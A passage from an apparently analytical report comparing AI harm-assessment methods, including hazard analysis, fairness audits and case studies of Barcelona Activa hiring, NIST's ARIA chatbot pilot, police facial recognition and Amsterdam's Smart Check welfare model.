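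Reinmund and colleagues studied how participants perceived the method, not whether it prevented harm, and they had no control group. They interviewed only 11 of the 26 participants. Both interviewees from the primary care network were AI fellows, so the study includes no interviews with the network's doctors and pharmacists, who would have to work with the tool. The group there also had less time, discussed three of the eleven cards and planned no remedies. Participants called the rating scale arbitrary. Some also felt that choosing remedies from a ready-made list limited their thinking, and the team has since added a brainstorming exercise.

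Practitioners who assess AI risks had similar reservations about FMEA and STPA. In summer 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies and spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. The practitioners welcomed the structure because their own procedures varied from team to team. Many already knew something like FMEA. They liked that STPA starts with harm to people, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager thought a company "would need to hire an entirely new type of person".

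Several practitioners doubted that they could draw a sensible boundary around a general-purpose model with no defined use. Others warned that arrows for control and feedback would misrepresent some human relationships. These were first impressions from people without safety engineering experience, so they are better evidence of the obstacles to adopting STPA than of how well it works. Rismani and colleagues also describe a limit that training would not remove. An analysis could make software that classifies people's gender slightly safer, but it would not settle whether that classification should be automated at all.

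### Hazards that organisations know about

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however high its area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model separates positive from negative cases. They argue more broadly that disasters are seldom freak events. People inside the organisation often know about the danger, but incentives, haste or fear of bringing bad news keep anyone from acting on it.

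Silicon Valley Bank is one example. An internal stress test correctly showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, but the bank did not want that result and changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A housing office that raised its risk tolerance after seeing a bad result would be responding in much the same way.

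Kroll and colleagues also criticise organisations for blaming the last person who could have intervened. In 2018 an Uber car in automated mode failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who only watch a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of the situation, so human backup is generally ineffective. This weakens the case for requiring housing officers to check every document. The tool is right in 93 cases out of 100, and after a few weeks the officers may approve the extracted text as automatically as they now approve the ranking. Fixing the document reader would be better because it would remove the hazard instead of relying on somebody to catch it.

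Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large internet services running, as a way to make organisations act on what they know. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and if a service exceeds the limit, new features have to wait. Managers can usually overrule this, but the process is designed to make that difficult. The housing office could similarly decide before launch to stop using the ranking if a monthly sample shows too many wrong refusals.

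Kroll and colleagues find haste, bad incentives and silence in organisations that suffered disasters. Many organisations with the same faults never have a disaster, so these examples cannot be used to estimate how much the faults raise the risk. They acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that although harm proves a system was unsafe, a system with no observed harm may still be unsafe.

They are cautious about hazard analysis too. They consider STAMP, the accident model on which STPA rests, promising for AI, but ask whether it suits systems that learn from examples and whether engineering terms can adequately describe ethical harms. They also worry that a very detailed analysis may persuade people that a system is safe when it has only passed the analysis. Some accident researchers even argue that added controls make a system more complex and therefore more dangerous. Leveson replies,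 and Kroll and colleagues agree, that controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it.

### How far to trust the results

The results depend on who does the analysis. In the study by Broccia and colleagues, two analysts worked independently, and both found only 7 of the 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 at the school. At the manufacturer, one analyst missed six hazards and the other missed two. At the school, one missed five and the other missed three. Using several analysts with different backgrounds is an obvious remedy, and Rismani and colleagues recommend it for PHASE.

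No analyst can show that a list of hazards is complete, but the overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of what is missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way, from how many animals turn up in two separate catches. At the manufacturer, one analyst found 9 hazards and the other 13, with 7 in common:

estimated total = 9 × 13 ÷ 7 ≈ 17

That suggests about two hazards that neither analyst saw. The same calculation for the school gives 9 × 11 ÷ 6 = 16.5, which suggests that both analysts missed two or three. These estimates are probably too low because they assume the analysts' findings are independent, and two people who know the same method are likely to share blind spots.

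Time is a more serious obstacle for a small office. For the insulin case, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. But the PHASE guide allows a small start, with three or four boxes in the first diagram and four or five control actions. The loop in the housing office is about that size, and a few people who know the work could probably draw it in an afternoon. Keeping it up to date after each change of software or policy would take longer.

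Likelihoods are often guesses in FMEA, Fairness Hazard Analysis and the card workshops. STPA doesn't require likelihoods, but it also doesn't help a team with thirty loss scenarios and money to fix five decide which to fix. Some likelihoods can be based on data. For example, the housing office can count how many applications arrive on busy days and how often officers open the files.

The biggest gap is in evidence that these methods prevent harm. The focus groups, the card trial and the practitioner interviews all collected opinions, and the evidence for PHASE comes from its developers' reflections on three cases and a pilot with students. Rismani and colleagues note that accidents fell in aerospace and medical devices after those industries adopted safety engineering. But regulation and company practices also changed, so the decline cannot be credited to hazard analysis alone.

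The housing office could test this directly without much difficulty by having an independent reviewer re-examine 500 random decisions made before the new requirement and 500 made after it. If the share based on seriously wrong scores fell from 4.2 to 1.4 per cent, the reviewer would find about 21 such decisions in the first sample and 7 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A similar office that changed nothing would be a useful comparison, in case the vendor had improved the document reader in the meantime. To learn whether STPA was worth the effort, a third office would have to spend the same number of hours on a different method.

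## What different methods found in the same systems

The best evidence so far for comparing these methods comes from real systems that people have examined in more than one way, though an experiment with matched offices would be the fairest comparison. Four cases allow a partial comparison: a public employment agency in Barcelona, a set of chatbots that NIST tested, police facial recognition in England and Wales, and a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam.

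### Hiring at Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds job candidates for employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, an outside vendor's recruitment platform. In an audit published in August 2026, Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 entries in the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

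A vacancy passes through seven stages:

1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people on the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

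The agency keeps no record of the search keywords, the profiles the search left out, or the analysts' reasons for leaving somebody off a shortlist. Analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records whether they do. The agency also does not know how TalentClue matches and ranks people, because the vendor treats its method as proprietary.

The overall results look fair. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which gives a disparate impact ratio of about 0.93. Galdón-Clavell reports that the difference is not statistically significant. But the hiring figures are less certain than the rest, because the agency does not systematically collect information on what employers do with its shortlists.

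At the shortlisting stage the gaps are larger, mostly in full-time and better-paid jobs.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

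The gaps in the two higher salary bands and in full-time jobs are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the tests treat every entry as independent when many belong to the same people. Differences in experience could still explain the full-time gap, but Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot, because analysts decide whom to match with which vacancy.

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3 per cent of the men and 10.4 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.77. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of the matched candidates but 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women were matched to lower-paying vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference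 was statistically significant in 12 of those, so sector does not fully explain the salary gap.

The records contain no candidates over 55, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Older people may not register, analysts may filter them out, or somebody may have cut them from the data before the audit. Galdón-Clavell counts even the last possibility as a finding, since it would show that outsiders cannot audit the system properly. For an unemployed 58-year-old, though, being filtered out of searches is a much bigger problem than being missing from the audit data. The agency could find out which happened by looking in its own database.

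The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. If women's and men's rates had both halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points, so women's position relative to men's also improved. The audit does not establish why, and it found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to close the gap. An auditor who looked at only one year would have found a serious disparity in 2017 but a small one in 2022.

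#### How far the figures can go

The records don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so nobody can check whether equally qualified women and men had equal chances. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher education at rates 40 to 42 per cent below those for high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women held most of the degrees, so education may explain part of the gender gap.

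Sex is missing from 24 per cent of the records and country of origin from 14.5 per cent. Some of the groups are also small. Analysts shortlisted 3.5 per cent of non-binary candidates and 11.9 per cent of men, but the non-binary group had only 285 entries. None of its candidates reached an employer, but this is weak evidence of bias. The agency forwarded only about 0.5 per cent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate 285 entries would have produced one or two referrals.

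The audit's figures for candidates from outside the EU are inconsistent. It reports that 0.077 per cent of the 242 people in this group were forwarded to employers, but even one person would be 0.4 per cent. Galdón-Clavell describes the findings on origin as indicative, which seems too strong for these figures.

The data also cannot show how much the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts each contributed to the unequal outcomes the audit found. The author works for Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, and recommends continuous evaluation, which outside firms could help provide. This is a reason to look closely at the claim that narrower audits would have missed the ratios, though not to distrust the ratios themselves.

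#### A wider method or a finer breakdown

Galdón-Clavell lists five disparities that a "model-only" audit would have missed: disparities in mid-salary jobs, in full-time jobs, in salaries within sectors and among women aged 46 to 55, and the absence of older candidates. But nobody tested TalentClue alone, and the near-parity between registration and hiring already includes the decisions of analysts and employers, so it is not a model-only result. An overall average concealed the disparities, much as the housing office's ratio of 1.06 for all flats concealed the 0.67 for sought-after ones.

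| Finding | What it took to find it |
|---|---|
| Gaps in mid-salary and full-time jobs | The same ratio, calculated at the shortlisting stage and split by salary and hours |
| Gap among women aged 46 to 55 | The same ratio, split by sex and age |
| Salary gaps within sectors | A different measure from the same records |
| Shrinking gender gap | The same measure, repeated for each year |
| No candidates over 55 | An outside benchmark, the labour force survey |
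| Unrecorded keywords and reasons | A description of the whole process |
| Undisclosed matching rules | An attempt to get information about the vendor's software |

A fairness assessor with the agency's records and enough time could have produced the first four rows, while the last three required information from outside the records. But with hundreds of possible breakdowns in a spreadsheet, the assessor would have needed a reason to calculate the ratio at the shortlisting stage. A description of the process provides that reason by showing that one analyst decides the shortlist alone and writes nothing down. A standard audit under New York's Local Law 144 would not have required a breakdown by age, salary or working hours.

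### The ARIA pilot

NIST tested software in several ways in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Five organisations submitted seven chatbots built on generative AI for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). NIST planned to trace the same tasks through three levels of testing (*ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024). Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing shows how people engage with it in regular use.

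Each of the three scenarios stood in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the chatbot should do | The risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a television series without giving away the plot | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that respect the user's diet and preferences | Harm from personalisation, such as harmful bias |
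| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | Confident false statements |

Model testers used three fixed prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. In one, they asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for a coeliac patient. Red teamers tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers asked whatever they liked within the scenario until they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire.

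#### How NIST scored the chatbots

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring and applies it to three of the applications. People, not AI systems, did all the judging. Annotators read 196 conversations and answered fixed questions, such as whether the chatbot had broken a rule or given outdated information. The 51 red teamers and 19 field testers also gave their own opinions.

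The team converted every answer to a risk score from 0 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. They combined the answers to each question, then the questions, and then the annotators' and testers' views. They mostly used averages, but took medians for some of the field results. The application's overall score is its highest score across the three levels. A chatbot that scores 1, 2 and 6 gets a 6 overall, so low scores at two levels don't offset a high score at the third.

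| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application got its worst score at a different level of testing. The travel planner did very well on the fixed prompts and less well under attack. The meal planner looked much riskier in laboratory tests than in the field, where its score based on the testers' own opinions was only 2.03. The usual worry is that laboratory tests understate risk.

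Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the fixed prompts may not resemble what people ask about meals. The third seems plausible for at least one prompt, a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The model testing score, which determined the overall score, also comes from a small sample.

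The television chatbot shows why it helps to ask users as well as annotators. Field testers gave it a middling 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers. The annotators, who read the conversations, gave it 3.26 for broken rules. Both can be right, because under NIST's rules a chatbot also fails if it withholds information it is allowed to give. A chatbot that says too little about a series can therefore break the rules and annoy users without revealing the plot. Testers who had not seen the series may also have missed spoilers.

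#### Can the levels be compared?

The full report, NIST (2025), warns that comparing the applications with one another is not meaningful, because their scores come from different tasks. Scores from different testing levels within one application are also hard to compare, because the people, the prompts and some of the questions change between levels. Model testing includes no user opinions, and red teamers and field testers filled in different questionnaires.

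A fairer comparison uses a single question that annotators answered at all three levels. For the meal planner, their score for problems with basic functionality was 9.00 in model testing, 3.15 in red teaming and 1.88 in field testing. For outdated information, the scores were 4.24, 3.35 and 5.12. The field was much safer than the laboratory on basic functionality but slightly worse on outdated information.

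None of the scores has a margin of error, so we can't tell which of these differences would recur if the tests were repeated. The annotators' judgments also varied with the procedure. Across all applications, 29 per cent of clear verdicts in the uncalibrated annotations recorded a broken rule, compared with 18 per cent in the set that NIST calls calibrated. After testing had ended, the team decided which questions would count towards validity and reliability.

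The levels would be more comparable if model testers replayed the field testers' prompts and field testers tried some of the fixed ones. NIST could then separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of having a human user. The pilot would still leave out institutions, because nobody in it had to decide on an application, meet a deadline or answer a complaint.

### Police facial recognition in England and Wales

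Police forces have to make decisions using their software's output, and the people they stop have not chosen to use that software. Radiya-Dixit's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) sets out questions for outsiders to ask about police use of facial recognition and applies them to three trials. A 2023 conference version with Gina Neff, under the same title, presents the method as a way to bring ethical and legal questions into algorithm audits.

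Live facial recognition software compares the faces in a crowd with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. South Wales Police tried it from 2017 to 2019, and London's Metropolitan Police tried it ten times between 2016 and 2019. In a third trial, from December 2021 to March 2022, officers in South Wales photographed individuals with a mobile phone and compared the pictures with custody images.

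The audit has 41 yes-or-no questions. They include whether the force limits who can go on the watchlist, whether it tested the software on different groups in realistic conditions, whether officers check matches reliably, and whether an independent ethics committee can veto the project. Each "yes" scores one point, with no partial credit. A question scores zero if the public cannot find out the answer.

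| Section | Questions | South Wales, live | Metropolitan Police, live | South Wales, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | 19 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

#### Accuracy in the laboratory and on the street

The Metropolitan Police has often defended its software by citing a NIST evaluation that found high accuracy. Radiya-Dixit objects that NIST used standardised, high-quality images, while the police were scanning faces in the street. In the London trials, only 19 per cent of the software's matches were confirmed as correct, compared with 24 per cent in South Wales.

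The laboratory and street results are more compatible than they seem. In an example from the audit, the software scans a crowd of 10,000 people and reports ten matches, three of them correct. It has wrongly matched only 7 people in 10,000, a false positive rate of 0.07 per cent, yet 70 per cent of its matches are wrong. Hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist, so even a very low error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Poor images probably made the results worse in London, but a figure like 19 per cent could occur without them.

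When the software wrongly matches someone in the crowd, what happens to that person depends on whether an officer notices the mistake. Among the matches that officers accepted and then confirmed or ruled out by approaching the person, 69 per cent were correct in South Wales and 36 per cent in London. Human review therefore helped, but most of these matches in London were still wrong. These figures depend on officers' decisions, so testing the software alone could not have produced them.

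#### A technical pass

The phone trial is the clearest case of a system that did well on a technical measure and badly in other respects. The software returned the right person as the top result every time officers used it, which earned it the point for performance in deployment. South Wales Police had also tested it beforehand and found no evidence of bias, but did not publish the make-up of its test data.

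The remaining problems concerned whom the police could search for and who supervised the police. The watchlist contained all of the force's custody images, however minor the offence, including pictures of people who had not been convicted. According to Radiya-Dixit, the police may not lawfully keep those pictures. The ethics committee was part of the force and included police officers, and nobody consulted the public before or during the trial. More accurate software would not have solved any of these problems, and it might have made matters worse for innocent people in the custody database.

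#### What the scores measure

Courts and other researchers had already examined the two live trials. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal ruled the South Wales deployments unlawful for three reasons. The rules did not make clear where the police could use the software or whom they could put on the watchlist, the data protection assessment was deficient, and the police had not taken reasonable steps to check for racial or gender bias. Researchers at the University of Essex concluded that a court would probably find the London trials unlawful too.

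The audit agrees with them, but this is weak independent confirmation because Radiya-Dixit used the Bridges ruling to write the legal questions. The audit adds more on matters outside the court case. It found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest against the arms trade without a policy on protests, and that 63 per cent of those attending the ethics committee came from the force.

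The totals also depend partly on how much a force publishes. The phone trial scored zero for human review because the police had published no evaluation of it, so the score does not show how well officers reviewed matches. Every question counts equally, so publishing a procurement contract adds as much to the total as showing that the use of the technology is strictly necessary. Radiya-Dixit acknowledges these limits and states that the work comes from a commitment to challenge technologies that infringe human rights. The report supports a ban on police use of facial recognition in public spaces. A police officer might have chosen different questions, though it is hard to think of a reasonable set on which all three trials would have done well.

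### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam examined its Smart Check model before and during use, and then stopped using it. The model selected welfare applications for investigation, a task caseworkers had done before. Investigators can ask for an applicant's bank statements and visit their home, so even an investigation that finds nothing can cause distress and delay payments. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers had.

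MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud algorithm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis. The city disclosed its code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

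#### The bias tests and the correction

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender or nationality. The city first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The results show again how much depends on the measure of fairness. "Wrongly flagged" here means that an investigation was not warranted.

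| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

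The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, a step Pulitzer Center calls rare. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, officials might have assumed that scrapping the model would leave them with a fair process.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. In the other cases, they did the reverse. After retraining, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap between parents and people without children grew, but the city had not checked for that.

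#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find something hardly changed. One likely reason is that more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants in practice. The threshold for flagging was therefore probably too low. The city could have fixed that, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

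The city gives a different account on its openresearch.amsterdam project page, which says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources disagree on whether the pilot had a comparison group. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim of improvement rests on a comparison with cases from an earlier period.

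The two verdicts on bias may be closer than they look, because a statistician could reasonably call the same 22 per cent difference inconclusive or significant, depending on how often the model wrongly flags people. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the figures would be about 195 and 160, and chance would produce such a gap less than 4 per cent of the time.

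The public would have learned little of this from the official Algorithm Register. Its entry for Smart Check, listed as *Researchworthiness*, includes the city's impact assessments and states that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry marks the model as out of use but still presents these advantages and omits the pilot's results.

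#### The objections of welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. City staff first presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, in autumn 2021, but in March 2022 the council advised them to stop.

The council had three main objections. It considered some variables, including age, discriminatory. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also worried about the lack of transparency and democratic control. In response, the city removed age and other variables, but it went ahead with the pilot.

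The city's presentation to the council had covered a bias analysis, according to openresearch.amsterdam, but the council gave its advice about two months before the test that showed heavy bias against migrants and men. The advice did not predict which groups the model would treat worse. Consultation appears cheaper and quicker than the project itself, which cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project's manager doubted that the council would ever have accepted such a system. A group that rejects every fraud model will be right whenever one fails, so this case alone is weak evidence of how well consultation predicts failure.

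A bias test could neither confirm nor refute the objection about proportionality. Even if Smart Check had wrongly flagged every group at the same rate, someone would still have had to decide whether catching a few incorrect applications justified scoring every applicant. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, similarly argued in November 2023 that the city had not shown the model to be necessary enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

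Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Some staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The city council agreed with the decision the following April, and the work went back to caseworkers. The city had measured the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised study of human bias in the welfare process.

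### What the comparisons can support

None of these cases had separate teams apply different methods to the same system with equal time and access, so they cannot show which method finds the most harm for the effort. They can still disprove some general claims. The phone trial in South Wales disproves the idea that accurate software makes a deployment acceptable, and Amsterdam's pilot casts serious doubt on the idea that a bias corrected in testing will stay corrected in use. The meal planner in the ARIA pilot is a counterexample to general criticism of laboratory tests, because it scored worse on fixed prompts than with real users.

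Four cases of this kind would be a poor sample for estimating how often the methods disagree, even if all four had the same result. Auditors and journalists have more reason to publish a case when a wider investigation finds a problem despite a reassuring number than when it finds nothing new.

Broader methods also have an advantage in any informal comparison, because an auditor who asks 41 questions will usually find more faults than one who calculates a single ratio. Some of those faults may never hurt anyone. A fair comparison would require following the people affected and counting both the predicted harms that occurred and the harms that nobody predicted. The agency in Barcelona could not do this even for hiring, because it does not systematically learn what happens to the people on its shortlists.

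## Where the methods overlap and what they leave out

Nobody has compared the six methods under equal conditions, so an organisation has to choose between them based on what each one examines and requires. The last column of this table gives a typical false reassurance, meaning a result that may be true but that a hurried manager could mistake for proof that the system harms nobody.

| Method | Examines | When | Access needed | Produces | Harms it reaches best | False reassurance |
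|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audit | A model, or the product around it | Before purchase or launch, and after updates | The ability to send inputs; internal documents to find causes | Test results and a list of faults | Quality of service, representational | The tool passed its tests |
| Fairness assessment | Outcomes or errors, by group | Mostly after enough real cases have accumulated | Records of decisions and of people's groups | Rates, gaps and ratios | Allocative, quality of service | The overall ratio is close to 1 |
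| MAP function | The context of use | Before design, purchase or launch, with later revisions | Staff, vendor documents and people affected | A record of uses and risks, and a basis for the go/no-go decision | Any type that somebody on the team thinks of | Every item has an entry |
| Value Sensitive Design | The values of those affected | Ideally before the design is fixed | Time with people affected, including those who never use the system | Stakeholders, values and design changes | Interpersonal, and allocative harm through exclusion | Everyone we asked was content |
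| Requirements traceability | Commitments and what became of them | From the start of a project into operation | Policies, contracts, test reports and logs | A matrix and its gaps | Any type that a commitment covers | No cell is empty |
| Sociotechnical harm analysis | Interactions of people, software and organisations | Before launch and after major changes | People who know how the work is done | Hazards, scenarios and new requirements | Allocative and interpersonal | The list of hazards is long |

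The methods also find different problems in the housing office. "Partly" means that a method raises a problem only as a possibility, or finds it only with extra data, a candid answer or a well-chosen question. The audit column assumes that the auditor examines only the vendor's tool.

| Problem | Model audit | Fairness assessment | MAP | Value Sensitive Design | Traceability | Harm analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
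| 1. Foreign documents | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| 2. Sought-after flats | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| 3. No internet access | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| 4. Busy days | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 5. No reasons or corrections | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 6. Unchecked human review | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

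A model audit, a fairness assessment, Value Sensitive Design and a harm analysis are together enough to find all six problems in the example. Each of the four reliably finds a problem that no other method does. Still, the example is a weak reason for an office on a tight budget to drop MAP and traceability, because its problems were invented to show differences between the methods. The office also needs a step for deciding whether to go ahead and a way to check that it fixed the problems it found.

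### What the available tests cover

Researchers have proposed far more measures for models than for whole systems. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani and colleagues sorted 791 measures from 257 papers by the part of the system each one assesses. Some measures assess several parts: 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent the output, 25.4 per cent people's interaction with the output, and 16.2 per cent the data. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), only about 3 per cent assess the full system. Most of those concern environmental effects such as total energy use, which would not help a housing office find out why it is refusing the wrong applicants.

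Quality-of-service harms account for 6.7 per cent of the measures. This figure probably understates their coverage, because Rismani and colleagues classified each measure by how its original paper described it. The same gap in error rates between groups could count as a quality-of-service harm in one paper and an allocative harm in another.

Only 26.9 per cent of the measures had a stated criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, an office that learns its tool gets 7 per cent of scores seriously wrong has no guidance on whether to stop using it. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The papers therefore do not show that a better score means fewer people come to harm, though the measures may still be useful.

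These papers date from before 2024, so the review leaves out newer tests of chatbots and AI agents. It also counts each proposed measure once, regardless of how much it is used. The disparate impact ratio therefore counts the same as a measure nobody has used since its publication, however many employers calculate the ratio.

Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system fits into its surroundings. They started with 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates, and kept 58. Of these, 65.5 per cent only propose a method. The searches covered mainly academic databases and ended in November 2024, so the count doesn't measure how rare such audits are in practice.

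Even in this selected group, 69 per cent of the documents assess technical performance, while 10.3 per cent assess whether a system's parts are compatible and 6.9 per cent assess oversight. One study claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of melanomas a model detects. A hospital would also need to know what doctors do when they disagree with the model's result.

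Some evidence suggests that tests are scarce where harms are common. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025), a research proposal, reports from earlier work that 69 per cent of real-world AI harms arose in interactions between people and AI, and that fewer than 10 per cent of safety evaluations covered such interactions. The first figure depends on which incidents become public, and newspapers are more likely to report a chatbot's shocking reply than a slightly unfair ranking. The figures also count different things, harms and evaluations, so they cannot show how many more evaluations of these interactions would be enough.

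### Where the methods do the same work

Several methods could fill in parts of MAP. An office can record system requirements (MAP 1.6) in its traceability matrix, adding an owner and a test for each. A hazard analysis suits the item on human oversight (MAP 3.5) because it gives reasons an officer might approve a wrong score. The office can use its hazard list and interviews with refused applicants for the items on impacts and feedback (MAP 5.1 and 5.2). The fairness item in the next function, MEASURE 2.11, involves much the same work as a fairness assessment, so the office needs to do this work only once and can keep the results as its NIST records.

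The reverse is harder, because MAP describes what a team should know without prescribing how to find it out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this early stage matters because it determines which impacts an organisation emphasises, whom it involves and how it measures success. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. A housing office, for example, could map its intended uses without asking what happens if somebody uploads a forged payslip.

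Overlapping records can make evidence look stronger than it is. If the office copies one applicant's complaint into its map, its hazard list and its matrix, the three documents will match, but they all rest on one interview. An independent check would need a new source, such as a random sample of files.

Two methods can also lead to conflicting recommendations. For example, the officers' objections ruled out the log that the office needs to check whether it is keeping its promise of human review. A manager then has to decide, preferably giving written reasons that applicants and officers can challenge.

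### From a value to a log

The methods are more useful when one supplies what the next needs. For example, if the office is about to refuse an applicant because the tool misread a birth certificate, protecting that applicant takes several steps.

| Step | Result | Method | If the office skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Applicants want to see the facts used against them and correct mistakes | Value Sensitive Design | Nobody asks for a way to correct files |
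| Hazard | A correction arrives after the last suitable flat has gone | Harm analysis | The office invites corrections too late |
| Requirement | Before refusing, the office sends the applicant the facts the tool extracted and waits seven days; the head of lettings is responsible | Traceability | The idea stays in the interview notes |
| Test | Invented applications show whether the notice reveals a misreading and whether a correction changes the score | Model audit | The notice may leave out the misread fact |
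| Log | The software records every notice, correction and new score | Traceability | Nobody knows whether notices go out on busy days |
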